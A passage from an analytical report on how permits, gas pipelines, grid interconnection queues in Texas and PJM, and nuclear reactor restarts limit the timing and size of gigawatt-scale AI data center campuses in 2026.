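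The ruling doesn't bind MDEQ, which isn't a party to the case. An MDEQ spokesperson said the agency takes the opinion seriously but will wait for the litigation to end before making sure its policies comply (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). MDEQ maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. Judge Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. She had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) but had not ruled on the injunction when she issued the October 30 opinion. At the end of November, the government asked her for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

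The NAACP has the stronger argument on the central legal question, and EPA's January rule and a federal judge's opinion support it. xAI's strongest point is that its regulator told it in writing that it needed no permit. That might reduce a penalty, even if it doesn't excuse the violation.

A fine alone would hardly matter to a company of this size. MDEQ has separately accused xAI of starting construction in Southaven without water permits, an offense with a maximum fine of $25,000 a day, and the company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million. A gigawatt of computing that rents for $10 billion a year brings in that much in about five hours. Even a fine of $1 million a day would take less than 4% of that revenue. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, but an appeal could delay it until 2027, when xAI has already agreed to remove them.

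### Project Jupiter's changing plans

Project Jupiter began in February 2025, when New Mexico signed a memorandum with BorderPlex Digital Assets, a new Texas company. In September, Doña Ana County approved $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for the campus. KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026) takes these dates from a report by the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, which is suing the county over the bond approval. Oracle notes that the report comes from organizations in litigation against the project, and the developers' lawyer disputes parts of it.

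Project Jupiter's developers first planned to use gas turbines, and their permit applications put emissions just under the federal threshold for a major source. The applications drew more than 7,000 public comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the plan and redesigned the power plant around Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which cut potential NOx emissions to about 37 tons a year, far below the threshold.

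The cleaner plan didn't lead to a quick permit. In July the state's Environment Department ordered a public hearing because of strong public interest and complaints about how people's names had been used (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). Much of the opposition by then concerned greenhouse gases, which the fuel cells would still release. One report put the potential emissions at 10.1 million tons a year (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*), and another, in October, put them at 8.8 million (Willis, 2026, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*).

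The department first set the hearing for October 19, then brought it forward to September 14 after Oracle met the governor, according to KSFR's *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (2026). It also had to overhaul its comment website because of many fraudulent comments supporting the project.

In late August the state Supreme Court halted the process. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, had argued that a hearing was premature because the plant's gas pipeline didn't have its approvals yet. The developers warned that a long pause could make it "impossible" for the state to decide by its November 23 deadline, but the court refused to allow even the preliminary filings (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). The court lifted its stay on September 17 without explanation. By then the official in charge of the hearing had stepped down after opponents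 accused him of bias, and the department had no replacement (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

The stay lasted less than four weeks. The developers set the project back more by changing the design again in October. They proposed an enforceable cap on the plant's output, so that it would never use more than 1,600 MW of its 2,462 MW of fuel cells. They said this would reduce emissions by about 35%, which is the share of capacity that the cap would leave idle. Such a limit lowers a plant's potential to emit, but the department had to review the new figures. Its lawyers wrote on October 22 that the application was "not ready for primetime".

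On November 3 the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing, which they had rescheduled for December 7. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the department couldn't estimate how long its review would take. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the developers also gave up their right to a decision by November 23, because the department might otherwise have refused the permit and forced them to start again.

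The next decision will probably fall to a new administration. Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data center development on her first day in office while the legislature writes rules. It isn't clear whether the pause would stop a campus already under construction.

Opponents also object to the emissions figures, which Bloom calculated by testing one 65-kilowatt fuel cell and multiplying the result by 37,800. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, argues that this could magnify a small mistake almost 40,000-fold, but multiplying doesn't change the percentage error. Actual NOx emissions would have to be nearly seven times the estimate to reach 250 tons. A better reason for doubt is that one cell may not represent thousands of cells as they age.

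Cox also asks why the developers want 862 MW of fuel cells that the plant would never use. Some could serve as spares, but a 54% margin is far larger than that of the engines at Shackelford. The cap helps settle the disagreement about the campus's size. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 1,600 MW supports about 1.1 to 1.3 GW of IT power. That fits the 1.3 GW Holbrook and colleagues reported, and the companies say the cap doesn't change the computing they plan. Epoch AI's figure of 1.75 GW would need at least 2,100 MW, so the campus could reach it only with a large grid connection.

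In October, Oracle proposed a limited grid connection linking the campus to El Paso Electric, the local utility, for late construction work, first tests and emergency backup. In return, it offered the county and local customers a package it valued at $600 million, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). Most of this is credits on electricity bills, worth $55 million a year for three years and $25 million a year for another 15, or $540 million in total. The package is large for one county, but a 1.3 GW campus would bring in $600 million in about 17 days at $10 billion per gigawatt a year. Some residents told the commissioners that they were "not for sale" and asked them to postpone the vote, due on December 8, until 2027.

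### Why a nearby pipeline isn't a gas supply

A gas pipeline that runs past a campus may have no spare capacity, because pipeline companies sell most of it in advance under firm contracts. A customer with a firm contract pays for its share of the capacity every month, even if it doesn't use it, and in return the pipeline must carry its gas even on the coldest days. Other customers buy interruptible service, which is cheaper but stops when the firm customers want their full amount. This usually happens in a cold spell, when homes need gas for heating and power plants are running hard. A campus without a grid connection has to stop computing when its gas is interrupted.

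For a firm gas supply, the developer needs a contract with a gas producer or trader, firm space on the main pipeline, and a branch line to the campus with its own metering station. If the main pipeline is full, its owner must add compressors or lay a second pipe, and will normally do so only when customers sign contracts for ten years or more. A company that plans to use its generators for three years, until it gets a grid connection, may have to pay for gas transport long after that.

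A campus with a load of 1,300 MW would need 260 million cubic feet of gas a day if it used gas at the same rate as the engines at Nexus Hubbard. A tanker truck carries about 10,000 gallons of liquefied natural gas, which becomes roughly 0.8 million cubic feet of gas, so the campus would need more than 300 trucks a day, or about one every five minutes. Trucks can therefore help a campus open its first buildings while it waits for a pipeline, but they can't realistically supply a whole gigawatt campus for months.

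Backup fuel is another partial solution. Many turbines can switch to diesel stored on site, but fuel cells and most gas engines can't. Choosing fuel cells made Project Jupiter's air permit easier to justify but left the project more dependent on the pipeline.

Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, is building that pipeline, which was due in August 2026 and is now due in February 2027. New Mexico is a major gas producer, so regional supply isn't the problem. A pipeline that forms part of an interstate system needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the approval process includes an environmental review that opponents can challenge. New Energy Economy also used the unfinished approval to attack the air permit.

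Texas is faster partly because a pipeline that starts and ends inside the state normally doesn't need FERC's approval. Texas also produces more gas than any other state and has a dense network of pipelines, so a developer can often choose a site with several suppliers nearby. In West Texas, wells sometimes produce more gas than the pipelines can carry, and the local price has fallen below zero. A campus near the wells gives producers a buyer that doesn't depend on those pipelines.

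Texas also makes it easier to get air permits in stages. Smaller plants can use standard permits with fixed conditions, while a major source needs a full review. The Shackelford plant is well above the 250-ton major-source threshold for NOx, but VoltaGrid's earlier permit for 709 MW let the company start building while it waited for the full permit.

Suppliers can usually suspend even a firm gas contract in Texas during an emergency like the freeze of February 2021. In that freeze, wells and processing plants froze or lost power, and the state's gas production fell by almost half at the worst point. For an off-grid campus that aims to have power 99.9% of the time, one bad storm could cause as many hours of outage as that target allows over several years.

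### Months gained and lost

The dates give a rough measure of what each company gained or lost.

| Case | Actual or expected date | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 turbines | Running in June 2024 | Permit still pending in mid-2025 | About 12 months gained |
| Southaven turbines, compared with waiting for a permit | First installed in August 2025 | Permit in March 2026 | 7 months gained |
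| Southaven turbines, compared with waiting for permanent machines | First installed in August 2025 | Eight in place by November 2026 | About 15 months gained |
| Project Jupiter hearing | Probably 2027 | September 14, 2026 | At least 3½ months lost |
| Project Jupiter pipeline | February 2027 | August 2026 | 6 months lost |

The gain at Southaven was smaller in computing than in electricity. SELC says Colossus 2 began operating late in 2025, perhaps four months before the permit and a year before the permanent turbines. A year is the more realistic measure of the gain, because xAI would have struggled to get a permit for turbines as dirty as the trailer-mounted ones.

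Project Jupiter's two delays overlap, so they don't add up to nine or ten months. Even with a permit on November 23, the plant would have had no pipeline gas until February. But the developers can't build the plant until they have the permit, and preparing the site and installing the first fuel cells will then take at least a few months. So the permit is now likely to determine the opening date. At revenue of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, each further month of delay costs about $1.1 billion.

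If Project Jupiter were delayed by a year, it could still open well before 2030, unless the new governor stops it. The delay would also have little effect on the size of the largest possible site, since OpenAI can send chips to its Texas campuses in the meantime, much as it did when it dropped the Abilene expansion. Permits and pipelines would limit the largest sites only if every suitable state became as difficult to build in as New Mexico.

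xAI's method is riskier now than it was in 2025. A company that put turbines on trailers today would be doing so after EPA's rule and Judge Brown's opinion, and would have to expect a lawsuit. But if the injunction comes too late to shut down any turbines, or an appeals court overturns the ruling, other companies may decide that a year of extra computing is worth the legal bill.

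## Connecting a gigawatt campus to the grid

Companies put up with lawsuits and unfinished pipelines because the usual alternative, a grid connection for a full gigawatt, takes longer. Federal and Texas regulators tried to speed up connections in 2026, but both efforts have partly stalled. In Texas, the country's fastest-growing data center market, the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving connections for large data centers in August. At the end of November there was no public sign that it had resumed.

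### Two separate queues

Data centers and other large consumers connect to the grid through a process called load interconnection, which has a separate queue from the one for power plants. A data center joins the power plant queue only if its owner wants to sell power from its own generators. The median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress, and people often mistakenly apply these delays to data centers.

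The queues still affect each other, because a utility can't promise firm power to a new campus unless the region has enough power plants. In its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the grid operator PJM argues that slow studies no longer hold most plants back. It says it has finished studying about 57 GW of projects and has signed or offered them connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of plants after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas. PJM mostly blames local permits and late equipment.

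This weakens the access view's case for auctioning places in the study queue, since faster studies alone wouldn't have built those plants. But PJM has an interest in defending its own process. Most plants due to open by June 2027 joined the queue between 2015 and 2021, and a project that looked profitable when its developer applied may have become unprofitable by the time PJM approved it.

### How a load request works

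The names and deadlines differ between regions, but a request for a large campus goes through roughly the same steps everywhere.

| Step | What happens | Time | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer states how much power it wants and when, shows that it controls the land, and posts a financial guarantee | About two months in Texas's new process | Missing data |
| Study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and list the upgrades it needs | About a year in Texas's new process | Other projects drop out and change the results |
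| Upgrades | The developer agrees to pay its share, and the utility builds substations and lines | Up to ten years for a major new line | Permits and land |
| Transformers and breakers | The utility orders and installs the equipment that links the campus to the line | Three to four years | Full factories |
| Energizing | The utility tests the connection and raises the supply in stages | Several years at some large sites | Too little firm capacity |

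Waiting for transformers and breakers can delay a campus's grid connection by years. A gigawatt campus draws power from high-voltage transmission lines, so it needs large transformers to lower the voltage and breakers to cut the current when something fails. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints*, from SemiAnalysis, that similar transformers at power plants now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. They describe a familiar pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because the equipment won't arrive sooner.

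The utility often pays no penalty for this, even when the developer has committed more than a billion dollars. But developers increasingly have to post large deposits or promise to pay for power whether they use it or not. Switch, a data center company, arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such promises.

If the utility orders transformers only after the study, the two steps together take four to five years. A rich developer could save up to a year by paying for the transformers before the study ends, at the risk of owning equipment it can't use. The developer can do little to speed up a new transmission line, which is why waits reach six or seven years in the busiest markets.

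### Why the queue is longer than the real demand

*Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that large consumers had asked ERCOT, Texas's main grid operator, for 63 GW at the end of 2024. Data centers alone had requested 143.5 GW in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, requests from all large consumers totaled 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. Texas's highest demand ever was 91 GW, on July 22, 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

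Nobody expects all the data centers in ERCOT's queue to be built. At Abilene's cost of more than $40 billion for 1.2 GW, they would cost about $14 trillion, nearly half of America's yearly economic output. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Part of the excess comes from duplicate and speculative requests, which developers are more likely to file when joining the queue is cheap. A developer who plans one 1,000 MW campus but files requests in five places adds 5,000 MW to the total.

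ERCOT has started to separate the serious requests from the rest. In September it provisionally divided the larger ones into three groups. The figures below come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, except the averages, which are calculated from them.

| ERCOT's group | Projects | Power requested | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, which keeps capacity allocated by earlier studies | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
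| Studied load, which must wait for a new study | 158 | 127.9 GW | 810 MW |
| Excluded for now | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

ERCOT thus excluded about 60% of the power requested. Even the base load group would raise Texas's record demand by almost three quarters, so some of those projects will probably fail too. The last column shows that the projects furthest along are well under half the average size of the others, so a gigawatt campus is more likely to be in a group with no guaranteed capacity.

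Texas is also making speculative requests more expensive. Most projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by late July to enter the new study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $65 million for a campus with 1,300 MW of facility power, or $325 million if the developer files for the same campus in five places. Under draft state rules, a developer who withdrew would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs (National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)). This may discourage speculators, but a gigawatt of computing that earns $10 billion a year would bring in $65 million in less than three days.

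Outsiders can't easily check which projects are real. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data centers to let it publish their answers to a state survey, and by early December the developers of only six had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

### PJM's shortage of firm capacity

A utility can build the lines to a campus and still lack the power plants to supply it. Grid headroom measures what is left for new consumers:

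Headroom = firm capacity − peak demand − required reserves

PJM buys firm capacity in auctions held before each delivery year. For the year starting in June 2027, it bought 134,478 MW. Utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 11,299 MW. The total, 145,777 MW, was about 6,517 MW less than PJM needed.

The reserve margin expresses the same shortage as a percentage. For every 1,000 MW of expected peak demand, PJM wanted power plants with a nameplate capacity of 1,200 MW, a margin of 20%. It got about 1,144 MW, a margin of 14.4%. PJM sets the target so that it should have to cut customers off for lack of generation on only about one day in ten years.

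The next auction, in July 2026, came out almost the same. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a shortage of 6,831 MW, about as much as five 1,300 MW campuses would use. The auction bought 3,733 MW more than the year before, but mainly because PJM gave plants higher ratings and more owners offered their capacity. New and upgraded plants added only 525 MW of firm capacity across the region, less than half of what one such campus needs.

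Paying more wouldn't have bought much more capacity in that auction. All the capacity sold at the price cap of $325 per megawatt per day. At that price, 1,300 MW costs about $154 million a year, or 1.5% of the revenue from a gigawatt of computing, so an AI company could afford to pay many times as much. But the cap holds the price down, and the auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, too late to start building a new gas plant. An AI company that wants extra firm capacity has to contract directly with someone who will build a plant.

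A shortage in the auction doesn't stop utilities from connecting new campuses. PJM says it may still be able to supply everyone, but with smaller reserves and more risk. Its forecast of peak demand rose by another 1,375 MW between the two auctions, largely because of new large consumers. PJM says a one-gigawatt consumer can appear within 12 to 18 months, much faster than anyone can build a gas plant. The first effect of this gap in PJM has been a less reliable grid for everyone.

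### Does the whole country run out by 2027?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues applied the headroom formula to each major US region, added up the results, and forecast that national headroom will turn negative by 2027. By their figures, the country is adding only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Data centers alone should add 21 GW of demand in 2026, and factories and homes need more power too.

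One forecast, based on construction records and satellite images, has gas plants adding less than 10 GW in each of 2026 and 2027 because too few are at an advanced stage. Developers are adding over 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, measured by nameplate capacity, but most of this doesn't count as firm capacity. Solar farms all produce at the same time of day, so another one adds little after sunset. Four-hour batteries help with short peaks, but once a grid has enough of them, its remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

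In its 2025 assessment, as cited by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, expects 13 of 23 areas to face capacity shortages at some point in the next decade. This supports the direction of their forecast but not its date, because the assessment covers ten years and includes part of Canada. PJM's auction supports the date for one large region. Negative headroom nationwide in 2027 is plausible, but that forecast depends on a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to the industry.

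Regional differences also matter more to a single campus than the national total. A developer can choose among the ten areas, out of 23, that NERC didn't flag. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues add that utilities often misjudge how much spare capacity they have, and that skilled developers find capacity others missed.

### The federal attempt to speed up connections

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider a rule for connecting consumers of more than 20 MW to the interstate grid. In April 2026 FERC promised to act by the end of June (POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026)).

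In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of grid service to campuses built beside power plants in its region, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes. For example, a 1,300 MW campus next to a 1,000 MW plant would need another 300 MW from the grid.

- With interim service, it takes the 300 MW whenever the grid can spare it, until the utility finishes the upgrades for a full connection.
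- With firm contract demand, it pays for a guaranteed 300 MW and may never draw more. If the plant fails, the campus must shut down 1,000 MW of load or supply it some other way.
- With non-firm contract demand, it agrees on an amount, but the grid may interrupt the supply.

All three allow the campus to connect without the upgrades it would need to draw the full 1,300 MW at any moment.

In its broader response on June 18, 2026, FERC told each regional grid operator under its authority to show that its rules for large consumers were adequate or to propose better ones (National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026)). This fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators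 failed to act (Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026)).

PJM proposed an interim service for new large consumers and a "bring your own new capacity" rule, which would have let it curtail those that came without matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A year after the Energy Department's request, a campus beside a power plant in PJM's region has better options, but an ordinary campus has gained little. FERC has also approved a fast track in PJM for studying new power plants, which takes about ten months. That should add firm capacity once developers have built the plants.

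The rejection may benefit campuses in the short run, because if PJM can't single them out, they share the risk of a shortage with every household in the region. But this gives state politicians a reason to resist new campuses, and states decide on the permits.

### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero in Texas

Texas has its own grid and is mostly outside FERC's authority. Its main law on large consumers is Senate Bill 6, from 2025. According to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), applicants must prove that they control their site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also accept being cut off in an emergency.

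ERCOT used to study each request separately. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission approved a new process in which ERCOT studies all qualified projects of 75 MW or more together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. A project classified as studied load may receive all the power it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch (ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026)). ERCOT planned to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and to publish a transmission plan for all of Batch Zero that fall (ERCOT (2026)).

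Batch Zero also has rules for campuses that need less from the grid. A campus with its own new generators can accept a limit on what it draws. In ERCOT's example, a 1,000 MW campus agrees never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. It can start with 100 MW and grow as it installs generators. A 150 MW campus without generators might instead connect at its full size but drop to 100 MW whenever ERCOT tells it to, until the utility has strengthened the local lines.

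ERCOT says the limit on drawing power lets a campus use more power sooner within the existing grid's limits, but doesn't speed up the connection itself. Bringing a power plant doesn't guarantee a place near the front of the queue either. The energy company NRG wants to build a 1.2 GW gas plant for one data center development, and ERCOT has conditionally classified the project as studied load, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026).

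Texas treats existing power plants differently because a campus that takes over a plant's output leaves less power for everyone else. Senate Bill 6 gives the commission a say over deals between campuses and existing plants. In May the commission approved a 760 MW campus beside the Freestone gas plant, on condition that the campus can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT.

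Crusoe's Goodnight campus shows how a large site can combine these sources. It has two agreements totaling 525.5 MW of grid-connected supply, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to have about 665 MW of gas turbines as well. The combined 1,190 MW or so would support roughly 1 GW of IT power if cooling is efficient. If the campus had to give up its whole grid supply in an emergency, the turbines could still run a little over half its load.

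### Abbott's pause and whether it has ended

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in ERCOT's connection process. He told ERCOT and the commission not to let any more connect until the audit was complete. ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study and stopped approving data centers of 75 MW or more to energize. The audit covers tax incentives, power and water use, ownership, and effects on nearby communities (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026)).

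The first pause seemed unlikely to apply to campuses that made all their own power, or to those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. On September 21 Abbott closed much of that gap by telling the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, to stop issuing permits for data centers too. Off-grid plants need air permits, so for eight weeks a company without one couldn't avoid the first pause by building its own generators.

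Only the second pause has publicly ended. TCEQ had resumed normal reviews by November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. As of November 28, the National Law Review found no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT expects to finish the audit by December 10, and the commission plans to discuss it on December 17.

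Even then, approvals may not resume for long. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November 3 election, promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). She takes office on January 19. The audit has at least made developers answer questions. In June, only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier state survey, but by December ERCOT had responses from 95% of the projects in the audit.

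The pause will have lasted more than four months by December 10. If the Batch Zero study slips as much, its transmission plan will come out in early 2028. The delay could be longer, because ERCOT must now verify that projects are ready to build before starting the study, instead of doing both at once (KERA News, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). BloombergNEF estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). If both figures cover the same projects, that is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, much less than a running campus would lose in four months.

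A pause on new approvals does the most damage to campuses that don't have them yet, and this one doesn't seem to have stopped Abilene, the best-known campus in Texas. Oracle said in September that six of the campus's eight buildings were finished. Epoch AI estimates that the other two started operating around November 1, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

### How far flexible load can help

The access view relies on campuses switching off when the grid is busiest. Works in Progress cites a figure of 76 GW for this, from a 2025 Duke University study by Norris and colleagues. They estimated how much constant new load each regional grid could supply if the new consumers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest peak the grid had already met.

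Suppose a region has a peak demand of 100 GW, and data centers add a constant 5 GW. The data centers have to cut back only when everyone else uses more than 95 GW. If this happens for 80 hours a year, by 1.5 GW on average, they give up 80 × 1.5 = 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh). That is less than 0.3% of the 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 GWh they would use at full power all year. It equals 24 hours of complete shutdown, although the cuts are mostly partial and spread over 80 hours. The study's 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the year, is also the equivalent in hours of complete shutdown.

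This is compatible with the forecast of negative headroom, which applies to consumers who want power at every hour, including the peak. A flexible campus is off at the peak, so it can connect even where headroom is zero. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could unlock tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow it down.

Many AI campuses could tolerate the interruptions. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to have power only 99% of the time, which allows four times as much outage time as the study assumes. PJM also sees signs that AI computing is more flexible than the work older data centers do, though it wants companies to provide better evidence. Finding a grid operator that offers flexible connections is harder. FERC rejected PJM's interim service, and Texas's version is part of Batch Zero, which is on hold.

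The national total doesn't mean that any particular substation can supply a gigawatt. The Duke calculation compares demand with past peaks across a whole region and doesn't model the lines inside it. Suppose a 1,300 MW campus connects to a substation whose lines have only 900 MW to spare, even on a mild night. The campus is 400 MW short in every hour of the year, so switching off for 22 hours won't help. It must build 400 MW of generation, wait for a new line, or stay smaller. Each new round-the-clock consumer and each flexible campus also uses some of the spare hours, so companies that connect later will face longer interruptions.

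### What one very large site can get from the grid

A site the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.9 GW. That is only 3% of Texas's record demand, but more than five times the firm capacity that new and upgraded plants added in PJM's last auction. The grid would also have to deliver all of it to one place. A developer probably has the best chance of getting such a connection where a utility will build power plants for the campus, as Entergy is doing for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

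In Texas, when a campus can connect depends mostly on which of ERCOT's groups it is in. A base load project keeps the capacity it already has and could reach full grid power before 2030 if its transformers are on order. ERCOT has asked the commission to let such projects continue through its stability assessments during the pause. A studied load project won't know how much power it gets until late 2027 or early 2028. If it orders transformers then and they take three years, it will connect around the start of 2031. If it orders them now, it might connect in 2030, but only if ERCOT gives it the power and it doesn't need a major new line. An excluded project can apply again in the summer of 2027 and is unlikely to connect before late 2031.

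Most companies that want more than a gigawatt at a new Texas site by 2030 will therefore have to generate much of the power themselves. A limited grid connection still helps, but the size of the site will depend on how much power its own generators can supply.

Companies that don't want to run a power plant could instead spread their computing across several medium-sized sites. The average base load project is 325 MW, so four could match the power of one 1,300 MW campus, probably years before a new connection of that size would be ready. Slow grid connections thus push companies toward medium-sized sites, as IFP expected, and limit the size of the largest grid-supplied campus more than they limit the industry's total computing capacity.

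## Nuclear restarts and their dates

Restarting a closed nuclear plant avoids some of the delays that hold up new gas plants, because the reactor and turbine already exist and the plant needs no pipeline. Companies are working to restart three American reactors: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania. Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1. The partial meltdown in 1979 happened in Unit 2.

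| Reactor | Closed | Capacity | Main buyer | First target | Latest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 2022 | 805 MW | Two power cooperatives | Autumn 2025 | No date given |
| Crane | 2019 | 835 MW | Microsoft | 2028 | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold | 2020 | 615 MW | Google | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |

### What a restart involves

An owner that permanently closes a reactor gives up permission to load fuel and run it, but the operating license keeps its original end date, which for Crane is April 2034. To regain that permission, Crane's owner, Constellation, has asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for one exemption and three license amendments. The NRC finished its environmental review in September, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Federal officials are also rewriting the evacuation plan and must test it in a full exercise.

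Meanwhile, engineers check equipment that has stood idle for years. Power Magazine reports that those at Crane are inspecting the steam generators, main generator, turbines and condensers. Crane and Palisades are pressurized water reactors. In each steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them, making the steam that drives the turbine. A cracked tube can let radioactive water leak into the separate supply, so the owner must repair or plug it.

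Duane Arnold is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam inside the reactor itself, so it has no steam generators that could crack. But a windstorm in August 2020 knocked down its cooling towers, and its owner, NextEra, is upgrading a control room that still has 1960s technology.

Training staff takes as long as preparing much of the equipment. WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026) reports that Constellation is training 90 reactor operators, a process that takes 18 to 24 months. About 150 of the plant's 600 permanent staff worked there before it closed. Crane's fuel should arrive by the end of 2026, but Constellation can't load it until the NRC approves.

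### Why Palisades is more than a year late

Holtec, which bought Palisades to dismantle it and had never run a nuclear plant, first planned to generate power in autumn 2025. Inspections then found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Workers began loading fuel in late August 2026, but one fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after they had put it in place. Holtec retrieved it with special equipment, over the objections of nearby residents who called the method untested, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). The equipment took two weeks to design and build, but the recovery held up fuel loading for at least a month, partly because the NRC had to approve the method.

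On October 29, Energy Secretary Chris Wright toured the Palisades plant and said it would start "in a few weeks", perhaps by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). On November 30, all 204 fuel assemblies were in place, but the reactor was still in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor to its normal operating temperature, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Reaching full power will then take several more weeks.

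Holtec no longer gives a restart date, but it has a contract to sell power by March 1, 2027. Early 2027 seems realistic if the tests find no serious problems.

More money probably wouldn't have prevented these delays. The federal government had offered Holtec up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees, and Michigan gave it $300 million. But nobody could know how many tubes had cracked until inspectors examined them, and no American company had restarted a plant after closing it for decommissioning.

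### Whether the reactor or the grid sets Crane's date

Constellation brought its target for restarting Crane forward from 2028 to 2027 and said in September 2026 that the project was still ahead of schedule. In March, however, Kearney reported for Reuters that PJM had told Constellation the plant probably couldn't connect to the grid until 2031.

The two dates reflect separate PJM decisions about when a plant may send power into the grid and how much of its output the lines could deliver when demand is highest. The second decision determines the plant's capacity interconnection rights. A plant without these rights can still sell electricity whenever the lines have room, but PJM doesn't count it as firm capacity.

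PJM approved Crane's request to reconnect from 2027, but PJM (2026) told federal regulators that its first study found Crane's full output depended on 70 grid improvements. Until those are finished, at the end of 2030 or later, PJM would have to study each year how much of Crane's output it could deliver. Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, said the 2031 date concerned only "full capacity credit for the asset," according to Nuclear News' *FERC decision on Crane restart coming in June or July* (2026).

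To get that credit sooner, Constellation asked to transfer 760 MW of capacity rights to Crane from two old units at Eddystone, its gas- and oil-fired plant near Philadelphia. Constellation had planned to close both units in 2025, but the Energy Department ordered it to keep them running. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor objected that the transfer could push upgrade costs onto other companies in the queue. FERC approved the transfer on June 1, finding that it could let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030 (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)).

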